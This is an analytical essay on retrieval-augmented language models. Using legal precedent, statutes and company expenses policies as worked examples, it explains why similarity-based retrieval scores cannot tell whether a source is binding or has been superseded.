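# Semantic similarity and binding authority in retrieval-augmented language models

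## How retrieval-augmented models find sources, and what makes a source binding

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions by combining a search engine with a language model, a program that writes text. The search engine finds relevant text in a collection of documents, and the language model uses that text to write an answer, usually with citations. Legal research services sell such systems to lawyers, and companies use them to answer questions from their own manuals and policies.

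A retrieval-augmented model's search mostly picks out text that resembles the question. But a document often settles a question only if it has the right authority, which depends on who issued it, for whom, when, and what has happened since. A court must follow some earlier decisions and may disregard others. A company's policy stops applying when the company adopts a new one. A document's text often includes none of this information.

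### From a question to a cited answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "retrieval-augmented generation" in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They wanted a model to draw on an outside collection of texts as well as what it had learned in training. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of commercial legal research tools, describes this change as a move from a "closed-book" to an "open-book" setting.

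Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into passages, or chunks, which the system stores, scores and retrieves as units. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each, with no overlap. Many systems now let neighbouring passages share some text. OpenAI's documentation page *Vector Stores* gives a default passage length of at most 800 tokens (words or parts of words), with an overlap of 400 tokens between neighbours. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), a test built on a wiki about the video game Minecraft, uses passages of up to 1,500 characters and puts the page's title at the start of each.

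A document's title helps because a passage separated from the rest of the document loses its context. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* (2024) gives the example of a sentence in a financial filing that reports that the company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter. Only other parts of the filing identify the company and the quarter. The loss can be worse in statutes. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) cites an item in Article 150 of the Brazilian constitution that names religious bodies and temples but doesn't say what applies to them. The prohibition that protects them appears earlier in the article, so if the text is split between the two, the passage containing the item no longer shows that they are protected.

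An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get nearby lists. When a question arrives, the system embeds it too and computes a similarity score for each passage, usually the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It keeps the k passages with the highest scores, where k is often between 5 and 20. This method, called dense retrieval, is useful because it can find a passage that shares no words with the question. In an example from OpenAI's retrieval guide, the question "When did we go to the moon?" scores 65% against a sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 and 28% against a sentence about eating a moon cake.

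Keyword retrieval, the older method, ranks passages by the words they share with the question, most often with a formula called BM25. Each word of the question adds this much to a passage's score:

weight × tf / (tf + k₁ × (1 − b + b × length / average length))

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and the weight is larger for words that are rare in the collection. The constant k₁ controls how quickly repeated occurrences stop adding to the score, and b controls how much the formula penalises long passages. Thakur and colleagues set them to 1.5 and 0.75. In a passage of average length, one occurrence of a word then contributes 0.40 of its weight, two contribute 0.57 and ten contribute 0.87, so repetition can raise the score only up to a limit. BM25 is good at finding exact strings, such as "Error code TS-999". In this example, which comes from Anthropic, an embedding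 search may instead return material on error codes in general.

Since the two methods miss different things, many systems run both. Cosines and BM25 scores are on different scales, so systems usually merge the results by rank alone. In reciprocal rank fusion, as Thakur and colleagues set it up, a passage's score is the sum of 1/(60 + r) over the lists in which it appears, where r is its rank in each list. A passage ranked third in both lists scores 2/63, or about 0.0317, which is higher than the score of about 0.0307 for a passage ranked first in one list and tenth in the other.

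Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that reorders the results of a fast first search. Nogueira and Cho (2019) describe such a pipeline in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, where the first search fetches perhaps a thousand candidates. Dense retrieval computes a passage's embedding before seeing the question, whereas their reranker takes in the question and passage together and outputs a probability that the passage is relevant. Nogueira and Cho trained it on pairs of questions and passages labelled relevant or not relevant, so it learns to estimate relevance to the question.

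Ready-made tools now combine these parts. OpenAI's file search tool for developers, for example, rewrites the user's question, splits a complicated one into several searches, runs keyword and dense retrieval, reranks the results and passes at most 20 passages to the model by default. OpenAI's retrieval service can also restrict a search by attributes such as region or date, if someone has attached those attributes to the files.

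In the last step, the model writes the answer. In Lewis and colleagues' original design, the similarity score was used here too. The model calculated how probable an answer was given each passage separately, and the system added up those probabilities, weighting each by its passage's score, so passages that resembled the question more had more influence on the answer. Current systems generally use a simpler method, placing all the chosen passages in the model's prompt with the question.

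*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia et al., 2025) distinguishes systems in which the model writes citations as it writes the answer from systems that draft the answer first and attach or check citations in a second pass. In both designs, a citation links a statement to a passage that is supposed to support it. None of the steps above establishes whether that passage still has any force, unless somebody has recorded this where the system can use it.

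### What makes a source binding

A source is binding when a given decision-maker has to follow it on a given issue at a given date. It is persuasive when the decision-maker may consider it but doesn't have to follow it. Courts provide the clearest examples, and the American federal courts are a convenient place to start because their hierarchy is simple.

*Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, 2025), a guide for law students at Georgetown, explains that a court must follow the decisions of higher courts that cover its location. The 94 district courts, at the lowest level, bind no other court. Each of the 12 regional courts of appeals binds the district courts in its territory, but not the other regional courts of appeals. The Supreme Court binds them all on federal law. A district court in North Carolina must therefore follow the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, while one in Ohio must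 follow the Sixth. The same Fourth Circuit opinion is binding in the North Carolina court but only persuasive in the Ohio court, so "binding" describes a relation between a source and a decision-maker and cannot be a property of the text alone.

Panels of three judges decide most appeals, but occasionally a court of appeals sits *en banc*, with all or most of its judges, and such a decision binds the court's ordinary panels. Courts also call their own earlier decisions binding, but in a weaker sense. According to Wayne, a court can reverse itself if it has better grounds than mere disagreement, but it can never reverse a court above it. State courts form separate systems, so a federal court of appeals does not bind the state courts in its territory, although the Supreme Court binds them on questions of federal law. A court's name is not a reliable guide to its rank, since the Court of Appeals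 is the highest court in New York but an intermediate one in Virginia.

Whether a source can bind also depends on what kind of document it is. Constitutions, statutes, regulations and court decisions are primary law and can bind. Textbooks, encyclopedias and articles about the law are secondary sources, and Scalia Law's *Sources of Legal Authority*, another guide for students, states that these never bind, however persuasive they are. This is a problem for similarity search, because a good textbook often answers a question in much plainer words than the statute does.

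Even the right court's opinion binds only in part. To bind, a source must be "on point", which *What are Mandatory, Persuasive, Primary, and Secondary Laws?* (Jamison, 2017) explains as addressing the legal question at hand. Lawyers also separate an opinion's holding, the ruling on a question the court had to answer to decide the case, from dicta, the remarks it made along the way. Only the holding binds. Suppose a court rules that the police need a warrant to search a mobile home and adds that it would probably take the same view of a houseboat. The remark about houseboats is dicta, even though it matches a later question about them almost perfectly. If a system extracts that sentence from the opinion, the reader may have no way to tell that it isn't binding.

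### How a source loses its force

A source's legal status also changes over time. De Martim, who works at Brazil's Federal Senate, treats a rule as in force on a given date only if a recognised legal act brought it into force by then and no later act has ended, suspended or replaced it. A new law may enter the legal order on one day and begin to apply on another, and a temporary law expires without a further act.

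Lawyers have separate words for the acts that take force away:

- A court *overrules* an earlier decision when, in a later and different case, it rejects the legal rule on which that decision rested. In 2022 the US Supreme Court overruled *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, the source of the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*.
- A higher court *reverses* a decision on appeal, in the same case. The losing party below now wins.
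- A legislature *repeals* a statute, or part of one, when it ends its force. Repeal can be express, or it can be tacit, when a new law is incompatible with the old one and does not mention it.
- A legislature *amends* a statute when it changes some of the text and leaves the rest standing. An amending act typically contains only the new wording, so anyone who wants the law as it stood on a particular day has to apply the changes one after another.

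*Superseded* covers all of these cases, in which a later act has deprived the source of some or all of its force. A decision that a court has overruled on one issue may remain good law on another, and a repealed statute may still govern events that took place before the repeal. The *status* of a source therefore includes whether it is in force, for whom, on what issue, and at what date. The *governing source* is the one that settles the matter once every superseding act is taken into account. American lawyers check status in a citator, a maintained record of how later sources have treated an earlier one.

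### The same pattern outside law

Much of this vocabulary has counterparts in other fields. A regulator approves a medicine for certain uses, and may later narrow those uses or withdraw the approval. A recall often covers only particular batches, in which case the approval stands and the pharmacist has to check the batch number. In computer security, a vendor may issue an advisory recommending version 2.1 of a program to fix a vulnerability. If version 2.1 is also vulnerable, the vendor will issue a second advisory recommending 2.2, but the first one remains online and is still clear, detailed and on topic.

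Binding authority applies less well to research papers, because nobody is obliged to follow a journal article the way a district court must follow the Supreme Court. Still, when a journal retracts a paper, others may no longer rely on its findings, and copies without the retraction notice can keep circulating. In these fields, as in law, the act that changes a document's status usually happens outside the document.

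### Two expenses policies

In a hypothetical example, a firm's question-answering system searches a collection that includes expenses policies from 2023 and 2025. The 2023 policy contains the sentence "When you travel for work, you can claim up to £140 a night for a hotel." The corresponding line in the 2025 policy is "Accommodation: reimbursement capped at £110 per night." The first page of the 2025 policy states that, from 1 January 2025, it replaces all earlier expenses policies.

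Today an employee asks, "How much can I claim for a hotel when I travel for work?" The 2023 sentence repeats most of the question, so keyword retrieval will favour it, and dense retrieval may well do the same. A reranker trained to judge relevance has no basis for ranking it lower, because the sentence is relevant and answers the question directly. The date of the 2023 policy is in another passage, on its title page. The notice of replacement is also in a separate passage, which does not mention hotels or travel and may never reach the top k. The model may then receive the £140 passage alone, or both figures with nothing to show which is current. If it answers £140, it can cite a real policy that contains that figure, and an employee who books a room at that price will lose £30 a night.

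The text of the 2023 policy did not change on 1 January 2025, so its embeddings and its similarity score for any given employee question stayed the same.

Telling the system to prefer the newest document would give this employee the right answer, but a 2026 staff newsletter with tips on cheap hotels is newer than either policy and binds nobody. If the 2025 policy covers only the London office, a colleague in Dublin is still under the 2023 one. Deleting the old policy would also cause problems. Lewis and colleagues pointed to replaceable collections as a way to keep a system's knowledge current, but an auditor checking a claim for a 2024 trip needs the rule that applied then. The auditor, the colleague in Dublin and the employee in London could all type identical questions, but only the employee should get the answer £110.

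## Why being on topic and being authoritative are different properties

The sentence with the £140 hotel limit is on topic for the employee in London, the colleague in Dublin and the auditor, but it gives the right answer to only two of them. Information science, the field that studies how people look for documents, has distinguished different senses of "relevance" since the 1950s. Some of its early definitions are closer to what the employee needs than a similarity score is. Legal theory also has an account of why a source can be binding regardless of its content.

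### How information science divided up relevance

At a 1958 conference, Vickery distinguished a document's relevance to a subject from its relevance to a user's needs. Mizzaro's *Relevance* (1997), a history covering about 160 papers, treats this distinction as a landmark and traces the many later attempts to define the two notions.

Cooper's *A definition of relevance for information retrieval* (1971) offered an exact definition based on logic. For a yes-or-no question, let r be the statement that the answer is yes. A stored sentence s is *logically relevant* to the question if there is a set of stored sentences M such that:

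s ∈ M, M entails r or not-r, and no smaller part of M is enough to entail it

A statement s is logically relevant to a question if some proof of the answer needs s as a premise. Suppose an employee asks, "Can I claim £140 a night?" The 2025 policy's cap of £110 does not prove that the answer is no, because the employee might be under a different policy. Together, the cap and the notice that the 2025 policy replaces all earlier ones prove it. The notice is therefore logically relevant, although a search by resemblance would probably miss it.

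However, the definition doesn't pick out the right answer. If a system treats "you can claim up to £140 a night" as a statement of fact, that sentence alone proves that the answer is yes, so it is logically relevant too. Somebody still has to decide which sentences may be used as premises.

According to Mizzaro, by 1973 Cooper was distinguishing logical relevance, which he treated as a matter of topic, from *utility*, a document's usefulness to the person searching. Cooper argued that tests of retrieval systems should measure utility, which he said depends on accuracy, credibility, place of publication, recency and authorship, among other things.

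Patrick Wilson revised Cooper's logical definition in the same year. His concept of *situational relevance* also takes into account the user's situation, goals and existing knowledge, and it includes documents that make an answer more probable without proving it. For example, the notice of replacement is highly relevant to an employee who has seen only the 2023 policy, but not to the manager who wrote the notice.

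According to White's *Patrick Wilson*, Wilson wanted indexes to describe writings by their possible uses as well as their subjects, but he saw little hope of this because someone would have to read and evaluate the writings first. He contrasted an aid, who can find whatever an index lists under a heading, with a consultant, who has read the material and can advise which items are worth using. A search that ranks passages by topic is like the aid because it finds material on a subject without evaluating whether it is worth using.

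Saracevic (1996), in *Relevance reconsidered*, sorted existing notions of relevance into five kinds. System relevance relates documents to the query as the software processes it, and topical relevance relates them to the query's subject. Cognitive relevance relates them to what the user knows and wants to know, situational relevance to the task at hand, and motivational relevance to the user's aims and satisfaction. Saracevic argued that the kinds depend on one another and that none of them is the only one that counts.

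### Six kinds of relevance in legal search

In *On the concept of relevance in legal information retrieval*, Van Opijnen and Santos (2017) adapted this scheme to law. They point out that a database about cars contains descriptions of cars, whereas a legal database contains the law itself. They kept four of Saracevic's kinds of relevance, replaced the motivational one and added another. Most of the resulting six can be illustrated with a search for "Dublin Regulation", the common name of an EU law that determines which country must examine an asylum application.

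- *Algorithmic relevance* is the match that the software computes between a query and a document. A search of titles for "Dublin" will miss the regulation, because the word does not appear in its official title.
- *Topical relevance* is being about the subject. A textbook chapter on how EU countries divide up asylum applications has it.
- *Bibliographic relevance* is being the document that the user asked for, which van Opijnen and Santos call "isness" as opposed to "aboutness". Here that document is Regulation 604/2013, or Dublin III. The system has to tell it apart from its predecessor, Dublin II, and from the Dublin Convention that came before both.
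- *Cognitive relevance* is a fit with the user's knowledge and needs. An introduction to asylum law may help a student and be useless to a specialist. Van Opijnen and Santos list authoritativeness among the criteria for this kind.
- *Situational relevance* is usefulness for the task. For a lawyer whose client faces transfer to another EU country, a judgment has it if it could change the lawyer's argument.
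- *Domain relevance* is importance within the law, whoever is searching. Constitutions outweigh ordinary statutes, for example, and the database of the European Court of Human Rights sorts its nearly 57,000 documents into four levels of importance.

Domain relevance takes account of a court's rank, but van Opijnen and Santos define it as independent of any user's request, so a document has the same importance for everyone. It therefore cannot represent binding authority, because the same ruling can bind a court in North Carolina and be only persuasive in Ohio.

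They also recommend using citations to estimate importance, reasoning that lawyers and scholars judge a decision's importance when they choose whether to cite it. But a decision can still be cited after it stops being binding. *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, for example, is still important to anyone who wants to understand *Dobbs*, which overruled it.

### Why retrieval research measures topic

Mizzaro observes that retrieval research usually concentrates on topic rather than the other kinds of relevance. One reason is how researchers test their systems. A test collection has a fixed set of documents, a set of questions, and people's judgments of which documents are relevant to which question. *Precision* is the share of returned documents that the judges marked relevant, and *recall* is the share of documents marked relevant that the system returned.

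According to Saracevic, most evaluations, from the Cranfield studies of the late 1950s to the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) of the 1990s, are based on a view of retrieval that leaves out everything about the user except the query. If the query doesn't mention a court or a date, neither can affect the result.

This approach had practical advantages. Someone other than the user often has to judge relevance, and judges disagree. Two large 1967 studies described in Mizzaro's history each found about 40 variables that affected people's judgments. In 1968 Lesk and Salton found only 30% agreement between users and other judges, but the differences did not affect comparisons between retrieval methods. Experimenters could therefore compare two methods without users' own judgments.

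In the early 1970s, Foskett called relevance to a request "public", because people in a field can agree on it, and relevance to a person's need "private". Binding authority fits neither category well. It is public in that lawyers can look it up and usually agree about it, but the request and the document's subject do not determine it.

The expenses policies show what a test based on topic rewards. Suppose the judges see only the employee's question about hotels. They mark the £140 and £110 passages relevant and the notice of replacement not relevant, because it does not mention hotels. Four systems would then score as follows:

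| Passages returned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| £140 limit | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| £110 limit | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| £140 limit and £110 limit | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| £110 limit and notice of replacement | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The test gives the same score to the system that finds the old limit and the one that finds the current limit. It gives a perfect score to the system that returns two conflicting figures without showing which is current, and the lowest score to the system that returns the current limit with proof that it is current.

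The fault lies in the relevance judgments, since precision and recall work equally well with better ones. An experimenter could tell the judges where the employee works and when the trip took place, and ask them to mark whatever is needed to establish that trip's limit. This takes more effort, and the judges have to know the policies. These judgments also serve as training data, as they did for Nogueira and Cho's reranker, so developers can build the same omission into a system before anyone tests it.

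### Believing a source and having to follow it

Wilson returned to the quality of sources in *Second-Hand Knowledge* (1983). People learn most of what they know about the world from others, and they don't trust everyone equally. Wilson used *cognitive authority* to mean influence on a person's thinking that the person would consciously recognise as proper. A doctor may have it on medicine, and a respected textbook may have it on its subject. In a passage reproduced by Encyclopedia.pub, Rieh (2005) distinguishes cognitive authority from administrative authority, which comes with a position in a hierarchy.

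A binding authority gives people a reason to follow it that does not depend on the content of what it says. Schauer (2008), in *Authority and Authorities*, explains this with an idea from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Most reasons do depend on their content. Schauer eats spinach because it is good for him, and if it were not, he would have no reason to eat it. But when a parent says "Because I said so", the child is supposed to have a reason to obey even if the child sees no merit in the order. Hart called reasons like this, which get their force from who gave the order, *content-independent*.

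Schauer's legal example is *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.*, a 1916 decision by New York's highest court. Judge Cardozo held that a manufacturer could be liable to a consumer with whom it had no contract. Cardozo needed reasons for thinking this was the better rule, but judges in lower New York courts afterwards had to reach the same result even if they found those reasons poor. Edmundson (2008) similarly argues in *Schauer on Precedent in the U.S. Supreme Court* that following a precedent as a precedent means disregarding how persuasive its reasoning would have been if it had never decided a case.

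Either cognitive or binding authority can exist without the other, as two of Schauer's examples show. A federal trial judge in Manhattan must follow the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit even if the judge thinks its members are fools. A judge on the Tenth Circuit, which covers other states, is not bound by the Second Circuit's decisions but may still follow them on securities law because the Second Circuit has more experience with the subject.

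Sources that a court may follow but doesn't have to are usually called "persuasive authority", a term Schauer concludes is a contradiction. Once an argument has persuaded a judge, the judge no longer needs the authority of whoever made it. A judge may also defer to the Second Circuit's expertise without understanding its argument. Schauer prefers to call these sources "optional".

Content matters because it determines what a source requires and which questions it covers. A system has to find material on the right topic before the material's authority is useful. But comparing content cannot detect a content-independent reason to follow a text unless the text identifies its source, and even then the reader needs to know what power that source had.

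Legal theorists have explained where this power comes from in two main ways. Hart described a *rule of recognition*, the standard by which a legal system's officials identify what counts as law. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen described a hierarchy in which each norm gets its validity from a higher one, up to a basic norm that lawyers must presuppose. De Martim builds requirements for legal search on both accounts.

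The hotel limit in the expenses policy binds employees because the board gave the finance director the power to set it. The board's own powers come from the company's constitution, which has force under company law. If the board never gave the director that power, the policy may not bind anyone, however official it looks, and an employee could read all of it without finding this out.

### Binding authority as a relation

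It helps to write binding authority as a relation with four terms:

B(source, forum, issue, date)

The forum is the court or other decision-maker. For a court decision, B holds if the issuing court can bind the forum, the holding covers the issue, and no later act has removed its force on that issue by that date.

The date is when the forum decides, while the date of the events is part of the issue. An auditor who examines a 2024 hotel bill in 2026 is deciding an issue about 2024, so the 2023 policy still binds the auditor on that issue.

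Suppose that in 2015 a panel of the Fourth Circuit issued the hypothetical ruling that the police need a warrant to search a mobile home, with its remark about houseboats, and that in 2023 the court, sitting en banc in another case, overruled it.

| Forum | Issue | Date | Does the 2015 opinion bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| District court in North Carolina | Mobile home | 2020 | Yes |
| District court in Ohio | Mobile home | 2020 | No, it is only persuasive, because Ohio is in the Sixth Circuit |
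| US Supreme Court | Mobile home | 2020 | No, because a lower court cannot bind it |
| District court in North Carolina | Houseboat | 2020 | No, because the remark is dicta |
| District court in North Carolina | Mobile home | 2024 | No, because the Fourth Circuit has overruled it |

The text of the opinion is the same in every row. In the four rows about mobile homes, a lawyer could also type the same question, "Do the police need a warrant to search a mobile home?" Any score that depends only on those two texts must then be the same in all four rows, although the opinion is binding in only one of them. Adding "North Carolina" and "2024" to the question would change the score, but it would help only if the system could connect those words with the opinion's status.

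The relation leaves out Schauer's point that an authority can be mandatory without being absolute. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a New York court refused to let a man inherit from the person he had murdered, although the state's statute on wills plainly entitled him to. The statute applied and bound the court, but considerations of justice outweighed it. So if B holds, the forum has to give the source its due weight, but in rare cases other considerations may outweigh it.

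### Whether relevance already includes authority

Researchers who study users might reply that none of this requires a separate concept. Cooper's concept of utility already included a document's source and date, and van Opijnen and Santos include authoritativeness. They also quote a definition by the Norwegian legal scholar Jon Bing that comes even closer to covering binding authority. Bing considers a source relevant if the user's argument would have been different without it, if the law's own rules require the user to consider whether it would have been, or if the user thinks it appropriate to consider this. The second condition covers much binding authority, since a lawyer cannot simply ignore a higher court's ruling on the point at issue.

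This is fair as a claim about the word "relevance". A judge of relevance who knew the forum, the issue and the date, and who looked up each source's status, could take B fully into account. But the judge would have to work out B first, and calling the result "relevance" does not make that easier.

Mizzaro's framework classifies kinds of relevance along four dimensions. The first is whether the thing being judged is a document, a representation of it, or the information that a reader gets from it. The second is whether it is judged against a query, a request, the need as the user sees it, or the actual problem. The third is whether the two are related by topic, task or context, and the fourth is time, since relevance may change. A similarity score compares a representation of a passage with a query, mainly on topic. This is far from what the user wants, which is information that solves the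 actual problem in its full context.

User-centred relevance also tends to depend on the user's own opinion. Wiggers, Verberne and colleagues investigated van Opijnen and Santos's framework by asking users of a legal search system, in a questionnaire, which of two results should rank higher and why. This is a sensible way to learn what lawyers look for, but it can't establish whether a decision binds a particular court, because that does not depend on what users prefer.

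White describes Wilson's related distinction between a user who feels satisfied and one whose need has been met. The employee who reads that hotels are covered up to £140 will probably be satisfied with the answer until the finance department rejects part of the claim.

### Where the line between binding and persuasive blurs

A harder objection comes from Schauer himself, who argues that sources gain authority gradually as courts use them. English courts once refused to hear citations to books by living authors. In 1945 the House of Lords cited Arthur Goodhart, who was still alive, and over time the practice became acceptable.

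An optional source can become nearly compulsory. Massachusetts appeal courts have cited Liacos's *Handbook of Massachusetts Evidence* more than a thousand times, and Schauer thinks only a brave or foolhardy lawyer would argue a point of evidence there without addressing it. A binding source can also carry little weight in practice. The Ninth Amendment is part of the US Constitution, but for a long time lawyers who relied on it could expect to be laughed at.

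Lawyers also cite sources for weaker reasons than either label suggests. According to Schauer, a citation "in support" often shows only that at least one court has reached the same conclusion, even if more courts have reached the opposite one. Similarity search can find many such citations, which will mislead a reader who takes them as a sign that the law is settled.

These examples count against always treating B as a strict yes or no. B could instead range from 0 to 1, with a high value for the *Handbook* in Massachusetts. The value would still depend on the forum, since the book has no such standing in Ohio, and on the date, since it gained its standing over time. The evidence for that value would come mostly from later court decisions, so a graded B would be no easier to determine from the source's text.

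Much of the law is also clearer than this. Schauer accepts that jurisdiction is generally a reliable guide to which sources are mandatory, and a federal district judge in North Carolina knows that Fourth Circuit holdings are binding. A system that sorts documents by type has more difficulty. Scalia Law's guide is formally right that secondary sources never bind, but a search tool that filtered its results by this rule would hide the *Handbook* from a lawyer preparing an evidence argument in Boston.

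## What a similarity score measures and what it leaves out

A similarity score comes from encoders, the models that turn texts into embeddings. Developers train encoders on questions paired with passages, and those pairs determine which texts score as similar. In the standard methods, a pair records that a passage answers or matches a question, but not whether the passage was still in force.

### Two encoders and a cosine

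*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz et al., 2020) describes a design that many dense retrievers still follow. One encoder turns the question into an embedding, and another does the same for each passage. In the paper, both encoders were built from BERT, a Google language model, and each embedding was a list of 768 numbers.

For a question embedding u and a passage embedding v, each with d numbers, the cosine is:

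cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The top line, called the dot product, multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The length of u, written ‖u‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If both embeddings have length 1, the cosine equals the dot product. Karpukhin and colleagues used the plain dot product and found that other measures performed about as well.

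Because the system computes passage embeddings in advance, each passage has a single embedding, which has to serve every user, court and date.

The design works well for finding answers. On Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, the top 20 passages it retrieved contained the answer for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25.

### What the training pairs reward

Each of Karpukhin and colleagues' training examples has a question q, one relevant passage p⁺ and n irrelevant passages p₁⁻ to pₙ⁻. If s is the similarity score, the loss, a number that training tries to reduce, is:

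L = −log [ exp s(q, p⁺) / (exp s(q, p⁺) + exp s(q, p₁⁻) + … + exp s(q, pₙ⁻)) ]

The fraction is close to 1, and the loss close to 0, when the relevant passage scores far above the others. If the relevant passage scores 2 and a single irrelevant passage scores 1, the loss is about 0.31. If both score 2, the loss rises to about 0.69. Training adjusts the encoders so that the question's vector moves towards the relevant passage and away from the rest. Researchers call this loss a contrastive loss.

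The important choice in training is which passages to label relevant. Karpukhin and colleagues used five collections, three of which supplied only questions and answers. For those three, they used the highest-ranked BM25 passage that contained the answer as the relevant one. They treated all other passages as irrelevant by default. They trained their best encoder with the relevant passages of other questions as irrelevant examples, plus one passage per question that BM25 ranked highly but that did not contain the answer.

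Suppose the firm with the two expenses policies trained an encoder this way on old helpdesk records, in which the answer to the hotel question is £140. The 2023 sentence would be treated as relevant. The 2025 line about accommodation could easily be chosen as the irrelevant passage, because it covers the same subject but doesn't contain "£140". Training would then move the question's embedding away from that of the rule now in force.

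Newer encoders use the same kind of loss with far more data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, had a language model write about 150 million training pairs, using prompts that varied the type, length, difficulty and language of the questions. Their encoders also accept a written instruction about what to look for, which the software places before the question, leaving the passage unchanged.

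### Why an overruling leaves the score unchanged

The score can be written as s(q, p) = cos(f(q), g(p)), where f is the question encoder and g is the passage encoder. It can change only if the question, the passage text or an encoder changes. When a court overrules an opinion, it issues a new document and changes none of these, so the old opinion's score for any given question stays the same.

The same argument applies to scores other than the cosine, including those of most rerankers. Zhang and colleagues' reranker, for example, takes the instruction, the question and one passage as input, and its score depends on the probability it assigns to "yes" versus "no" as the next word. BM25 is a slight exception. Its word weights and average passage length depend on the whole collection, so adding a new opinion can shift every score a little. But a new opinion that affirmed the old one in much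 the same words would shift them just as much.

In a small example, each embedding has two numbers and a length of 1. The question "Do the police need a warrant to search a mobile home?" has the embedding (1, 0), so each passage's cosine with the question is the first number in the passage's embedding. The collection includes the hypothetical 2015 Fourth Circuit opinion on mobile homes and the 2023 *en banc* opinion that overruled it.

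| Passage | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 opinion, overruled in 2023 | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 |
| Unrelated opinion about searching hotel rooms | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 |
| 2023 opinion that overrules the 2015 one | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 |

The system returns the two highest-scoring passages (k = 2). On the day before the overruling, the collection holds only the 2015 opinion and the one about hotel rooms, so the system returns both. On the day after, the collection also holds the 2023 opinion, but the system returns the same two passages with the same scores. The language model receives an overruled opinion with nothing to show that it is no longer binding.

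Raising k to 3 would retrieve the 2023 opinion, but in last place. A different question could also retrieve it. If the embedding of "Has the Fourth Circuit changed its rule on searching mobile homes?" were (0.6, 0.8), the 2023 opinion would score 1.00, the hotel-room opinion 0.96 and the 2015 opinion 0.80. But a user would have to suspect a change before asking this. These numbers are invented, and how often real superseding documents rank as low as the 2023 opinion did for the original question would have to be measured.

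The clause on the presumption of innocence in Brazil's constitution has had the same wording since 1988, but its status has changed. De Martim lists decisions on whether the state may imprison someone after a first appeal fails but before the conviction is final. A 1991 decision allowed it, a 2009 decision required a final judgment first, a 2016 decision allowed it again, and decisions in 2019 restored the 2009 rule. A fixed encoder would have given the clause the same score for a given question about imprisonment throughout.

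### Conflicting rulings can be as similar as agreeing ones

Measurements so far suggest that the embeddings of contradictory statements are usually not far apart. If they were, a system could still use that distance to detect some conflicts between retrieved passages.

Putta, Devasier and Li (2026) measured this in *CaseFacts* while building a test of how well models check plain-language claims about US Supreme Court law. They had a language model write short statements of legal principle, without names or dates, from expert summaries of 3,299 cases. Filtering left 7,583 claims, which form more than 25 million pairs. They computed the cosine for each pair with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the largest of Zhang and colleagues' encoders. They then sampled 1,000 pairs from each 0.1-wide band between 0.2 and 0.9 and took every pair above 0.9. Another language model judged which claims from different cases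 contradicted each other and which made the same point.

| Claims from different cases | Range holding 50% of detected pairs | Range holding 75% | Range holding 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradict each other | 0.820–0.918 | 0.805–0.926 | 0.703–0.949 |
| Agree | 0.902–0.934 | 0.852–0.945 | 0.804–0.969 |

Agreeing pairs of claims tend to score somewhat higher than contradictory pairs, so the cosine carries a little information, but a cosine of 0.91 is typical of both groups. A system that treated every pair above 0.80 as agreeing would accept nearly all the agreeing pairs and at least three quarters of the contradictory ones. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would exclude nearly all the contradictory pairs, but also at least three quarters of the agreeing ones.

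Most pairs in these ranges neither contradict nor agree with each other. Putta and colleagues checked all 199,203 pairs in the contradiction range and found 1,946 contradictions, or 0.98%. Among the 15,874 pairs in the agreement range, 12% agreed. They sensibly used cosine similarity to narrow down the pairs worth reading, then used a language model to decide how the texts in each pair were related.

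The exact limits of the ranges are uncertain. Bands with low similarity contain many more pairs but contributed the same number to the sample, so the sample under-represents any contradictions there. The judging model also reported contradictions in about 4.5% of a set of pairs that should have contained none, so some of the 1,946 contradictions are probably false. And a contradiction is not always an overruling. Only 500 of the 6,294 claims in the finished test are labeled "overruled".

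A smaller measurement outside law gave a similar result. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) studies facts that AI agents store and later update, and compares new statements with the originals. The average cosine similarity was 0.812 for 22 statements that contradicted the original and 0.800 for 32 that duplicated it. Cosine similarity scored 0.593 at distinguishing duplicates from all other pairs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

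Two contradictory statements can have a high similarity score because they are about the same thing. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy whose time limit changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the time limit.

The wrong version of a law can get a higher similarity score than the right one. De Martim considers the question "Did the right to housing exist in Brazilian constitutional law in 1999?" Article 6 of the constitution lists social rights, and an amendment added housing in 2000, so the answer is no. The versions of Article 6 share most of their words, so their embeddings are close together. But only the later versions mention housing, so one of them will probably match the question better than the version in force in 1999.

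### What documents lose when software cuts them up

A retrieved passage can leave out information about authority that is elsewhere in the document. De Martim imagines a user who asks, "Does Brazilian law exempt religious organizations from taxes?" The answer requires three parts of Article 150: the item that names religious bodies and temples, the opening clause that identifies the public bodies the article restricts, and the text above the item in the hierarchy, which forbids those public bodies to levy taxes on the groups listed below it. The item also doesn't show that its current wording dates from a 2023 constitutional amendment.

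Comparing the pieces with each other doesn't show how they fit together. As de Martim points out, similarity between two passages is the same in both directions, whereas the item depends on the opening clause, which does not depend on any one item. Overruling also has a direction, but in the warrant example the cosine between the 2015 and 2023 opinions is 0.80 in either order, so it cannot show which one overruled the other.

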